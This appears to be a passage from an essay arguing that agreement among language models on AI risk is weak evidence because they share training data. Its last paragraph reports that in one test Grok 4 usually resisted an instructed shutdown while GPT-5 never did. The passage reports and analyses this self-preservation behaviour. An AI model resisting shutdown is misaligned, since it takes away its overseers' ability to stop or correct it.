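If asked whether AI is dangerous, many language models would probably give similar answers, as the models in Kauk's survey did. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Asking several models is a little better than this, because their developers select and train them differently, but they have all learned from much the same public text. Some have also learned from text written by other models. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six existing models to write the documents they added to the training data.

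If a model found a new mistake in the AI risk argument, or a new reason to accept the argument, people could check the reasoning, so it would hardly matter what the model was trained on.

The overlap in models' training data also means that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are not three independent confirmations that machines resist shutdown. The differences between the models are more informative. Given the same instruction to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and Grok 4 usually did. Both were presumably trained on many of the same stories and essays, so the difference probably comes from their developers' later training.
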